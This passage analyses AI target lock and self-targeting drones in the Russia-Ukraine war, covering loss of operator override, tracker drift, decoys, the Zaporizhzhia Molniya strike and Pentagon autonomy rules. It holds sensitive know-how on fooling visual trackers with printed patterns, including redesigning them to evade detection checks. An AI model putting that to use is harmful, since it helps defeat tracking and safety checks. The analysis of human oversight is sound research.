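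### How far the override goes

CSIS's finding that operators can override autonomous functions is accurate before lock, when the pilot is still flying the drone. After lock, CSIS's account of VGI-9 describes only small corrections by the operator, which need a working link.

The study also presents AI as a move "from human control to human oversight" that lets a drone stay on its target after the operator's signal is lost. But an operator who receives no picture and can't send commands can't oversee the drone. It says Ukrainian forces "envision" a role in which operators can override autonomous weapons when necessary, which sounds more like a policy than a tested capability.

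CSIS's claim that people still make the decision to attack is better supported. In its accounts of VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module, a pilot marks each target. But the word "override" implies that the pilot can also stop an attack once it has started, which is a separate power from deciding to start one.

After target lock, the pilot in practice keeps control until a few seconds before the link fails, because reacting takes time. If the drone accepts only small corrections after lock, or the link fails as soon as the pilot locks on, that control ends at lock.

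Locking on from further away gives the pilot more time to reconsider. A Kolibri that locks on at its advertised range of 1,000 m and flies at 100 km/h would take 25 seconds to reach a 300 m jamming bubble around the target. For most of that time, though, an ordinary FPV camera wouldn't show a person standing next to the truck. Since the pilot can't predict when the link will fail, the only safe assumption is that the decision to lock on can't be reversed.

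## What happens when the drone follows the wrong object

An attack with target lock can hit the wrong thing in three ways. The pilot may mark something that isn't what it seems, such as a plywood howitzer or a civilian van. The pilot may mark the right truck, but the lock then moves to another truck or to a shadow beside the road. Or the lock may hold while the situation changes, such as when a civilian walks up to the truck or a targeted soldier raises his hands.

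| Error | What a connected operator could do | What onboard software could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator marks the wrong thing | Recognise the mistake as the picture sharpens, and abort if there is time | Little, unless the object clearly belongs to a category the software is set to avoid |
| The lock moves to something else | See the marker move, then mark the target again or abort | Sometimes a sudden jump or an implausible change in size |
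| The lock holds but the situation changes | Notice the change and abort if there is time | At most, that a new object has entered the picture |

An ambulance whose red cross only becomes visible at 50 m was always the wrong target, but in practice it belongs in the last row because the pilot sees the cross after locking on. Only a person who still has a link to the drone can act on that information.

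Target lock follows whatever object the operator selects, military or civilian. Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* describes a test outside Kyiv in which a drone from The Fourth Law locked onto a white Lada, a civilian car, from a height of 100 m. The drone broke off two metres from the car, so a very late abort is possible, at least in a test.

The middle column of the table also assumes that the operator is watching. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" attack. The operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone dives at it. One person could oversee several Hornets this way. But an operator who has moved on to the next drone won't see a child walk up to the previous drone's target, even if the link is perfect.

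### Why a lock drifts

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern tracking software finds several places in each new frame that might match its stored picture of the target. The tracker gives each place a confidence score and follows the highest. One place always scores highest, even when the target is behind a tree, so the drone keeps following something unless the designer has set a minimum score.

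Drift happens when the target stops resembling its stored picture or when something nearby matches that picture better. A truck that enters a shadow changes brightness within a few frames. Smoke from an earlier strike can hide half of it, and trees can hide all of it. At 40 km/h, a truck hidden for two seconds reappears 22 m further on, about three times its own length. The software has to search a wider area to find it again, and that area is more likely to contain another vehicle.

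More objects look like the target when the camera's resolution is low. With the camera assumed earlier, a truck and a pile of rubble of the same size are each about six pixels wide at 500 m. Static on the pilot's screen doesn't affect the software, but it can cause the pilot to put the mark in the wrong place.

If the camera is fixed to the drone, a gust or hard turn can also swing the target out of view. Trackers usually search near the target's last position, so they may lock onto a similar vehicle that is there when the view swings back.

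A tracker that keeps its original picture of a truck may lose the truck when it turns and shows a different side. Updating the picture more often doesn't remove drift by itself, because each update can add a little more of the background until the tracker follows the road instead of the truck.

Small error rates also add up. CSIS notes that real-time recognition means analysing at least 30 frames a second, so an 18-second approach involves about 540 frames. If the chance of a jump were only one in 10,000 per frame, about one approach in 19 would still end on the wrong object. (That assumes independent errors, whereas real ones probably cluster in difficult moments.)

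Weather can have a similar effect. The Kyiv Independent watched a test of the D4, a cheap attack drone that finds its target by matching images from a reconnaissance drone. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and it eventually found the right car. An FPV drone in its last 18 seconds does not have time to recover like this.

### The Lancet that hit a pile of debris

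According to the Institute for the Study of War, combat footage that appeared in late January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* describes the lock as shifting from the vehicle to the debris.

A recording of a drone's path can't establish why it followed the wrong object. The tracker may have scored debris higher than the target vehicle, an operator may have made a bad correction, or the steering may have failed while the lock held. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in February 2024 Western experts doubted how automated the Lancet-3 was and whether it could reliably recognise objects. Footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none attacking camouflaged targets. Weak recognition would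 explain that, but so would operators who preferred easy targets.

Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes an October 2023 video of an attack on what appeared to be an RM-70 rocket launcher. The operator held the target inside a large square on the screen, a green border and the words "target acquired" appeared, and the crosshair stayed on the target until impact. The drone evidently had some form of target lock, but the same display could appear whether the software recognised a rocket launcher or just followed a patch of pixels.

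According to SOFX, later Lancets displayed the names of vehicles, which suggests that the software had begun to classify objects. SOFX adds that this may help the drone select targets without direct human intervention. The labels are weak evidence for that, because the software could name a vehicle that the operator had already chosen.

The January footage probably came from the drone's own video link, as most such clips do. If so, the operator may have watched the drone turn toward the debris without the time or the controls to bring it back.

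### A printed pattern that misled three consumer drones

Someone can also cause drift deliberately. Xie and colleagues tested whether a printed pattern could mislead drones that follow and film a person. These drones draw a box around the person and try to keep it the same size. If the box shrinks, the control software treats this as the person moving away, and the drone flies closer. When the researchers put their pattern on an umbrella, the box shrank onto a small part of it.

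The researchers flew three consumer drone models ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started each flight 12 m from the person. It came within 9 m, close enough to be caught with a net gun, in six flights, and within 6 m in three. It never came close enough to crash. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 normally follow a person from about 2 m away, and the pattern led the Neo to crash in six flights and the X1 in eight. The researchers suspect that these two lighter drones lack a tracking check that the Mini 4 Pro has.

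Xie and colleagues also report success rates of up to 100 per cent against trackers they fully understood. Those figures warrant caution because, for safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand instead of flying it. Starting distances also ranged from 6 to 12 m, so some trials began within the 9 m that counted as success. Only one of the team's printed patterns worked on the consumer drones.

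The study doesn't test the same trick on a strike drone, and bringing an attack drone closer is no defence. Patterns designed for one tracker also rarely worked on another. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, which should make it harder to study, although they often build it from open-source components that anyone can examine.

A tracker can lock onto the wrong part of the picture with high confidence. On the Mini 4 Pro's remote control, the researchers could see the box shrink onto a patch of the umbrella. An operator watching that screen could have selected the person again. Xie and colleagues chose not to study attacks that only make a tracker lose its target, partly because an operator can fix that by reselecting it. Once a strike drone has lost the link to its operator, nobody can reselect the target, so even an ordinary loss of track may be permanent.

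Onboard software can catch some of these errors. As a drone closes from 500 to 250 m, a truck should roughly double in apparent size, so if the tracked object suddenly shrinks, the drone may be following the wrong one. Xie and colleagues tested more elaborate checks of this kind on recorded video. One check raised an alarm in 61 per cent of cases with the basic pattern and in less than 1 per cent of normal cases. When they redesigned the pattern to evade the check, the alarm rate fell to about 3 per cent.

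Another check compared the tracker's result with a second program that detects people and their poses. It raised false alarms in about 4 per cent of normal cases, but in 66 per cent when the person held an ordinary umbrella, even though the umbrella mostly didn't disrupt the tracking. A strike drone that aborted at every alarm would abandon many attacks on the right target whenever a branch or smoke covered part of it, but a less sensitive check would miss more wrong locks.

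### Decoys and striped trucks

Decoys cause the pilot to mark the wrong object, and both armies use them heavily. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023. *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025), the Ukrainian news site Focus's Russian translation of a *National Interest* article, cites a BBC report that for some kinds of weapon, more than half of those deployed in Ukraine are imitations. Volunteers can assemble a plywood copy of the M777 howitzer in minutes.

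If half the howitzers in an area are plywood decoys and pilots can't tell them apart when they lock on, a drone with an 80 per cent hit rate destroys a real howitzer only 40 per cent of the time. Target lock doesn't solve this, because it steers the drone just as well toward a decoy. A pilot who still has a link might recognise the decoy at 50 m and save the drone for another target, so the ability to abort has military as well as humanitarian value.

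Some decoys imitate people. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, citing The Telegraph in 2024, describes uniformed Russian mannequins lined up in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British think tank, told the newspaper that Russian soldiers often play dead when an FPV drone is overhead, and that mannequins could make operators doubt whether they had the right target. Playing dead also endangers the wounded, because a pilot who has seen it done may attack someone who really can't move.

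By November 2026, Russian troops were placing mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied territory, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. They imitate the mobile fire groups that protect convoys from drones. UNN says they are probably meant to deceive drones with machine vision, such as the Hornet-2, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work. The evidence about their purpose is also thin, since Berliner Zeitung traces it to a 12-second video and the suspicion of the Telegram channel that published it.

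Paint works the opposite way, by making a real target harder to recognise. In June 2026, RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had painted trucks with bold stripes. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said the stripes make a truck look unlike the images the software learned from. A human can still easily recognise the truck, but developers would need thousands of new images to retrain the software, and the Russians could then change the pattern. But Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that a Russian military channel thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current drones, though only practice would show.

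Stripes on a truck should matter most to software that must recognise the truck before following it. A simple pixel lock might even follow a boldly patterned truck more easily.

CSIS says both that AI can help drones see through decoys and that decoys can confuse it. Both can be true at different times, since developers retrain the software on new disguises and the other army then invents more. But retraining can also make the software identify too many objects as targets. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses. Each new disguise gives developers a reason to widen what the software counts as a military vehicle, even though civilians use the same roads.

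### Telling people apart

Kate Bondar said that software can't reliably tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or soldiers from civilians, and this still seems to be true. The 2026 accounts describe drones that are better at finding vehicles, but none gives evidence that they can tell a soldier from a civilian. De Cubber says recognition software learns to associate labels with colours, patterns, textures and gradients. A uniform provides those cues, but so does a farmer's old camouflage jacket, and a soldier who has surrendered is still wearing his uniform.

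On the cheap camera assumed earlier, a person 50 m away is about four pixels wide, too few to show whether his hands are raised or what he is holding. A better camera would help with that, but it couldn't show whether a man driving an ordinary car is delivering ammunition or going home.

Even accurate recognition software can flag many civilian vehicles where they outnumber military ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 vehicles on a road are military, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. On average, it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 4.5 civilian ones, so about a third of the flagged vehicles are civilian. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. In this example, that person would have to reject about a third of the flagged vehicles, perhaps from a blurred picture taken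 several hundred metres away.

### Compared with a jammed drone

A drone without target lock can also hit the wrong place when it is jammed. It may fall on a house or fly on with a live charge, so a fair comparison between target lock and human piloting has to account for pilots losing the link.

Without target lock, at a hit rate of 20 per cent, a crew loses four drones for each one that hits. With target lock, at 75 per cent, it loses one for every three that hit. If those rates are right, target lock produces about one-twelfth as many stray drones per hit, so each stray would have to be about twelve times as dangerous as one without target lock to cancel the benefit.

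A drone that locks onto the wrong object is probably more dangerous than a manual drone that is jammed. A jammed manual drone usually comes down near where it lost the link, which may be an empty field. A drone with a wrong lock steers toward something that resembles its target, such as another vehicle or building, where people are more likely to be. Twelve times as dangerous seems too high for open country near the front, which most civilians have left, but is more plausible on a busy road.

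But this comparison covers only drones that miss. When the pilot marks a civilian van by mistake, or a child walks up to a truck during the descent, the drone still reaches the object it locked onto, and the crew may record a hit. Suppose two marks in 100 are mistakes. At a 20 per cent hit rate, 100 launches hit an average of 0.4 wrongly marked targets. At 75 per cent, they hit 1.5. The share of hits that are mistakes stays at 2 per cent, so the total harm depends on whether the army uses its better hit rate to launch fewer drones or to attack more targets.

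For the child beside the truck, target lock is worse than jamming, because jamming might have brought a manually flown drone down short of the target. If the crew could have used a cabled drone instead, the pilot would also have had a chance to see the child and turn away.

### The missing count of wrong hits

Evidence of wrong hits consists mostly of individual cases, such as the Lancet footage and the Bumblebee that hit the outside wall of a warehouse. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) also reports a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, though that drone reportedly chose the target itself. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has acknowledged that AI "can make mistakes", according to the Kyiv Independent, but this general admission does not show how often they happen.

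Developers do measure errors in other systems. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, but gives no such figure for VGI-9, ZIR or The Fourth Law's module. The study also describes a Ukrainian defence ministry team that tests recognition software on a separate set of images, including some of tanks hidden in bushes or under nets, to measure how often it gives false positives. Those tests can reveal weak recognition, but they don't show whether a drone would stay locked on a tank throughout its dive.

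Published strike videos don't reliably show how attacks turn out, because units choose which ones to release and even a real hit may do little damage. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, though it still worked.

A useful count would cover every lock, not just the memorable ones, and record what the pilot marked, whether the link held, what the drone hit and who was harmed. Wrong locks after the link fails are the hardest to include, because the pilot's recording stops when the video does and any recording on board is likely to be destroyed with the drone. A second drone overhead can film the explosion, but its video won't show what the software was following.

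## Drones that find their own targets once the link is gone

If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has marked a target, target lock has nothing to follow. Suppose jamming starts 3 km short of a road that trucks use, and a truck becomes recognisable at 500 m. At 100 km/h, the drone flies for 90 seconds without a link before its camera can pick out a truck, and the pilot can no longer see the video by then.

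The crew could have the drone fly on to fixed coordinates, which may be enough to hit a building or a parked vehicle. But a truck travelling at 40 km/h covers a kilometre in 90 seconds, so the drone would have to search for it. Software that searches for trucks and attacks one it finds is performing target self-selection.

Jamming is one of several reasons to build such drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert, said AI could make Russian strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence, according to UNN, presumably because a drone without an operator has no need to transmit. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) adds that drone pilots have become prime targets themselves.

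### Between marking an object and leaving the choice to software

One way to draw the line is to count the objects that would satisfy the person's instruction. When a pilot marks a truck on the screen, only that truck will do. When a crew sends a drone to attack any truck on a certain road, every truck there qualifies and the software chooses among them. Several kinds of instruction fall between a marked object and a free choice:

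| What a person specifies | What the software works out |
|---|---|
| One object, marked in live video | How to follow and reach it |
| One object, shown in stored pictures | Which object matches the pictures |
| A site and a type of object | Which object of that type to attack |
| An area | What in the area counts as a target, and which target to attack |

Finding a target from stored pictures is the method closest to target lock. In the D4 test that the Kyiv Independent watched, the stored pictures showed the ground along the route and a practice car from every angle. The newspaper says this method could extend last-mile targeting to 100 km or more. A person chose the car, but a drone flying 100 km at an assumed 100 km/h would arrive an hour after that choice. If the car had left and a similar one had parked in its place, the drone might attack the wrong one.

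Giving a drone a type of target, rather than a specific one, can leave more of the choice to its software. An expert told UNN that a drone can carry a database of images of tanks, armoured vehicles and specialised transport, and perform its task independently. How much the software decides depends on how many targets of the chosen type are present. An instruction to attack a tank amounts to choosing a specific tank if there is only one on the road, but an instruction to attack a truck leaves most of the choice to the software if there are 30.

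The size of the search area matters for the same reason. A drone that searches within 3 km of a point covers 100 times as much ground as one that searches within 300 m. UNN also describes drones that an operator guides to the target's area and that start searching only after they lose contact. This keeps the search area small, provided the link lasts until the drone gets there.

News reports often blur these distinctions. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew toward a Russian position in 2025 and set the timing of their strike among themselves. People had apparently chosen the position, so the software may have controlled only the timing.

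### A drone without a control antenna

The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing attack drone. On 3 July 2026, Beskrestnov reported that one without the usual antenna for operator control had struck a Ukrainian facility. "The UAV had only a camera and a computer," he said (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*).

Beskrestnov predicted that navigation, target acquisition and attack "will become fully autonomous". Litnarovych was also cautious, writing that the drone "may be able to" continue its mission autonomously. The same day, the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua reported in a headline citing Beskrestnov that Russia was using autonomous Molniya drones with AI in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine.

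A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone by radio, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its target. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a longer Spanish version of Kramer's report, says such a drone could be flying a programmed route, but wouldn't need the Nvidia minicomputer that investigators found in later wreckage to do so.

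A Jetson Orin module found in a drone could have been used to navigate, follow a target or select one, and only its software would show which. A drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain also needs a computer, and Ukrainian officials found terrain images on one of these modules. United24 Media quotes an analyst who describes the Jetson Orin as a tool for terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile.

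### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station. According to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, the drone then chose its exact target, "most likely propane tanks".

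The drone was flying in a group of about six. According to El País, the regional governor, the city's air-defence commander and an air-defence crew on duty that day said none of them emitted radio signals. Ukrainian officials also said the Nvidia module wasn't encrypted, so they could read its code and see which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

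The code is the most important evidence, because a list of object types is of little use to a drone with no link to a pilot unless the drone selects the object itself. A target-lock system might also contain such a list, to help it follow what the pilot marks.

Only the Ukrainian side has described the code. Officials showed New York Times reporters the debris of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The outside confirmation therefore covers the hardware in similar drones, but not the code or what the fatal drone did in its last seconds.

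Kate Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Later accounts are less cautious, and by October LB.ua was reporting as fact that debris analysis had shown the drone chose its own target. There is reasonably good evidence, though from one side in the war, that Russia is flying drones designed to pick out an object near a destination. But it is an inference that this drone had picked out the propane tanks before it crashed.

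The drone never reached the tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was probably that the drone didn't avoid an obstacle, which could also happen to a drone flying to fixed coordinates. A pilot with live video might have flown over the building.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer, "Machines are making decisions to strike." In this case, people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software would have decided only which object there to hit. Local officials say Russia has repeatedly aimed its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

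Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. Sheeting would do little against a drone that flies to coordinates, so the defenders evidently believe the drones recognize targets by image, as the investigators concluded from the code.

### Earlier claims from both armies

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets by itself, with no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of up to six. The drones had differently coloured wings so that they could recognise each other. The institute cites a single article on a Ukrainian defence news site for the claim about target selection.

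The description resembles the V2U, another fixed-wing drone with a Jetson module. But Ukrainian air-defence experts told the New York Times that Russia began testing self-targeting on the V2U only several months before May 2026, and that some of those tests covered only the "last mile", according to El País. If they are right, the 2025 report was probably premature. The drone's parts could support choosing its own targets, but that doesn't show it was already doing so.

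Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, claims an even earlier case. He told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces tested ten quadcopters with a "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, reportedly in mid-2024. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched a set area. "Everything found in this particular area will be destroyed," Kokhanovskyi said. The operators had no video and couldn't intervene.

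24 Kanal reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in Kokhanovskyi's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody has published video of the attacks, and on such heavily contested ground something else could have killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal adds the caveat "if confirmed". As described, this is the clearest case of drones selecting their own targets, because people chose only the area, but the only evidence is a manufacturer's account and the later inspection.

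Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, described more recent tests in an interview for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). He said Ukraine had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio link, but hadn't mass-produced it. According to El País, he said the strikes targeted fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he also named this weapon as one of the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company.

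Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025 is often cited as an early example of autonomy. Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian air bases and said the drones hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a preplanned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets.

In this account, the drone follows a route that people planned, and a trigger then activates the warhead. "Activated" could mean that the warhead exploded or only that it became ready to explode. Neither step requires the drone to search for an aircraft. If the route passed over a row of parked bombers and the charge exploded above the first one the drone detected, the software would have determined which bomber was hit, but people would have chosen the row. UNIAN doesn't say how many of the 41 aircraft were hit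 by drones that had lost their signal, and the claim comes from the attacking side. Spiderweb is therefore weak evidence that drones chose their own targets, even if Ukraine's account is entirely true.

The Khartiia brigade has used the Bumblebee, a drone from Swift Beat, a company belonging to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua, soldiers from the brigade said in March 2026 that its AI could distinguish a specific target from a whole database, lock onto it and guide the drone to impact. They also said the drone could work with or without a pilot. That could mean that it searches for targets alone, or only that it flies a route and finishes an attack alone.

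Charter 97's summary of a January 2026 New York Times report lists the Bumblebee among drones that need no human intervention at the final stage. This matches the Borysivka warehouse strike, in which soldiers chose the building and a Bumblebee finished the attack. The Bumblebee's terminal guidance is reasonably well established, but the claim that it selects its own targets rests on only one possible reading of what the soldiers said.

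### How far developers and operators want to go

Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law sees full autonomy as a way to multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". Raising the hit rate from 20 to 100 per cent would give only a fivefold improvement, so most of the gain would have to come from each person launching far more drones. If one person had 100 drones arriving within ten minutes, they would have six seconds to examine each target and could hardly mark them all with care.

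Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy would already be feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that "massive deployment" was a different challenge. In 2025, the newspaper described it as nowhere in sight.

Fedorov told Kramer that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible, because this preserves soldiers' lives. That argument matters in Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. But it applies most strongly to soldiers who would otherwise be in trenches, and a pilot who marks targets over a satellite link can already work far from the front.

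Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone-guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years with enormous resources and still hadn't made a product people could be sure of. The comparison is fair for avoiding civilians, which requires software that is almost never wrong, but less so for hitting targets, because an army can tolerate a cheap drone that often misses.

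The newspaper also doubted that a small drone could carry a powerful enough computer, since a drone without a link can't use a remote data centre. The Molniya suggests that a small computer may be enough to find a propane tank, which is large, stationary and easy to recognise. Judging whether a driver is a soldier or a civilian is much harder. Cost is also a problem, since the cheapest Jetson Orin, at $249 according to Tom's Hardware, costs more than half as much as a $480 Lupynis-10.

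Serving soldiers mostly defend the human role in choosing targets. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment said his unit uses drones that track targets and guide themselves over the last metres, but none that select and attack targets alone, according to 24 Kanal. As reasons, he cited humanitarian law and the need to avoid civilian casualties, Glavcom reports. Dmytro Zhluktenko, who welcomes target lock, told Business Insider that all systems now on the battlefield "largely have a human in the loop", UNIAN reports. His statement is hard to reconcile with the reports from Zaporizhzhia unless he meant only Ukrainian systems or didn't count tests.

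There are military objections as well. An expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 km alone could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Anthony King of the University of Exeter argues that human control is more effective at this stage of the war, according to Glavcom. Iryna Terekh runs the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, which uses image matching for final corrections, but she told UNN that a human should make the final decision.

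Some experts argue the opposite, that future weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit (Kramer reports the argument without naming them). Software that calls off a strike on a school bus would be an improvement on a shell. But it could do that just as well when a person has marked the target, so this is a reason to let software call off strikes, but not to let it choose targets.

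An army that requires a person to choose each target will have to forgo some attacks when jamming starts early, or pay for a cable or satellite link. Stored pictures partly solve the problem for buildings and parked vehicles, because a person can study the target before launch, but they don't help against a truck that nobody has photographed.

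## What laws and military policies assume about human intervention

Rules on autonomous weapons mostly require a person to choose the target, but rarely require that the person be able to stop the attack afterwards. A pilot who marks a truck and then loses the radio link has met the first requirement, but could not meet the second if a law or policy included it.

### What the Pentagon counts as semi-autonomous

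The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the American military develops and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It doesn't bind Russia or Ukraine, but researchers often borrow its definitions, as CSIS did in its study of Ukrainian drones.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This category expressly includes terminal guidance that homes in on selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them.

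A drone that follows the truck its pilot marked therefore counts as semi-autonomous. The definition requires the pilot to control the choice of target, but not the drone's flight after that. Some American weapons already work this way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 attack drone could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link. Operators flew it for most of the mission and had to give up control only for the final dive.

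Applied to the drones in this war, the directive's categories would probably work out like this:

| Weapon | Likely category | Must an operator be able to stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabled drone that a pilot steers by hand until impact | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No rule |
| Drone that follows a truck the pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No explicit rule after the target is selected |
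| Defensive gun that picks its own targets while a person supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, by definition |
| Drone that searches a road for any truck | Autonomous | Not necessarily, but senior officials must approve the weapon |

The directive clearly requires human takeover only in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. Such weapons can skip the senior review if they defend bases, ships, vehicles or similar assets against objects such as incoming missiles. The strictest takeover requirement therefore applies to weapons whose supervisors are often close enough to switch them off by hand.

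Other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, according to an essay on the US defence website War on the Rocks. Even a drone that hunts for trucks with no link to an operator could pass the review.

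### Where the category ends

Under the directive, a specific target group is a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class of target or a particular model of tank. A row of parked bombers could qualify, but "trucks on this road" could not. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks from the original formation.

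The same difficulty arises when a pilot's mark lands between two parked cars and the software moves it to one of them. The drone would still be semi-autonomous if the pilot meant to attack either car. But if the pilot meant only one, the software has made part of the choice that the directive reserves for a person. The directive doesn't address this kind of correction.

Classification also depends on how a force uses a weapon. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, without a data connection, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts therefore called the drone fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator performs its strikes. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly count as autonomous based on their technical abilities, but the company's chief executive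 said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

A semi-autonomous weapon that locks onto the wrong target is still semi-autonomous, because the category depends on what the weapon is supposed to engage. The directive treats the result as an unintended engagement. Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", which, according to the directive, doesn't mean never engaging targets.

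Two general provisions could still support a demand for an abort command. One requires that trained operators have clear procedures to deactivate system functions. The other, one of the department's principles for military AI, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A system that accepts only small corrections after lock, as CSIS describes VGI-9, would be hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of either provision. Neither states that the ability must survive jamming, but the directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who take countermeasures and lists jamming among the causes of failure, so it would be hard to justify testing an abort command only without jamming.

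### End the engagement or ask the operator

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander allows an attack on a truck along a particular 200 m of road, within 20 seconds of target lock. The drone can measure time and estimate its position from its camera images. If the truck drives past the end of that stretch, the drone has to break off or get the pilot's approval to continue, and if the link is dead, it can only break off.

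Losing the link doesn't trigger the rule by itself. A drone that loses contact 300 m out but is still following the right truck inside the permitted area can finish the attack. If trees hide the truck and the tracker settles on a different one 40 m further on, the drone should stop, because the operator intended to hit only the first. The software may not detect the switch, though, so the rule works best for limits a machine can measure.

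A commander may also intend to attack only if no civilians are near the truck. On a strict reading, a drone that can't recognise civilians can't check this condition, so it should stop when its pilot can no longer check either. On a more lenient reading, the commander met the condition by having the pilot check before lock. The wording favours the lenient reading because it requires "sufficient confidence", not certainty, that a weapon will stay within its limits. But a check made from 500 m away with a poor camera gives little confidence that no civilians are near the truck.

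### The clause on lost communications

An earlier version of the directive, issued by the Department of Defense in 2012, explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to plan for degraded or lost communications. In that case, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected.

That clause prohibited drones that respond to jamming by looking for another target. It would still have allowed target lock, so if the pilot marked a truck before the video failed, the drone could go on to hit it.

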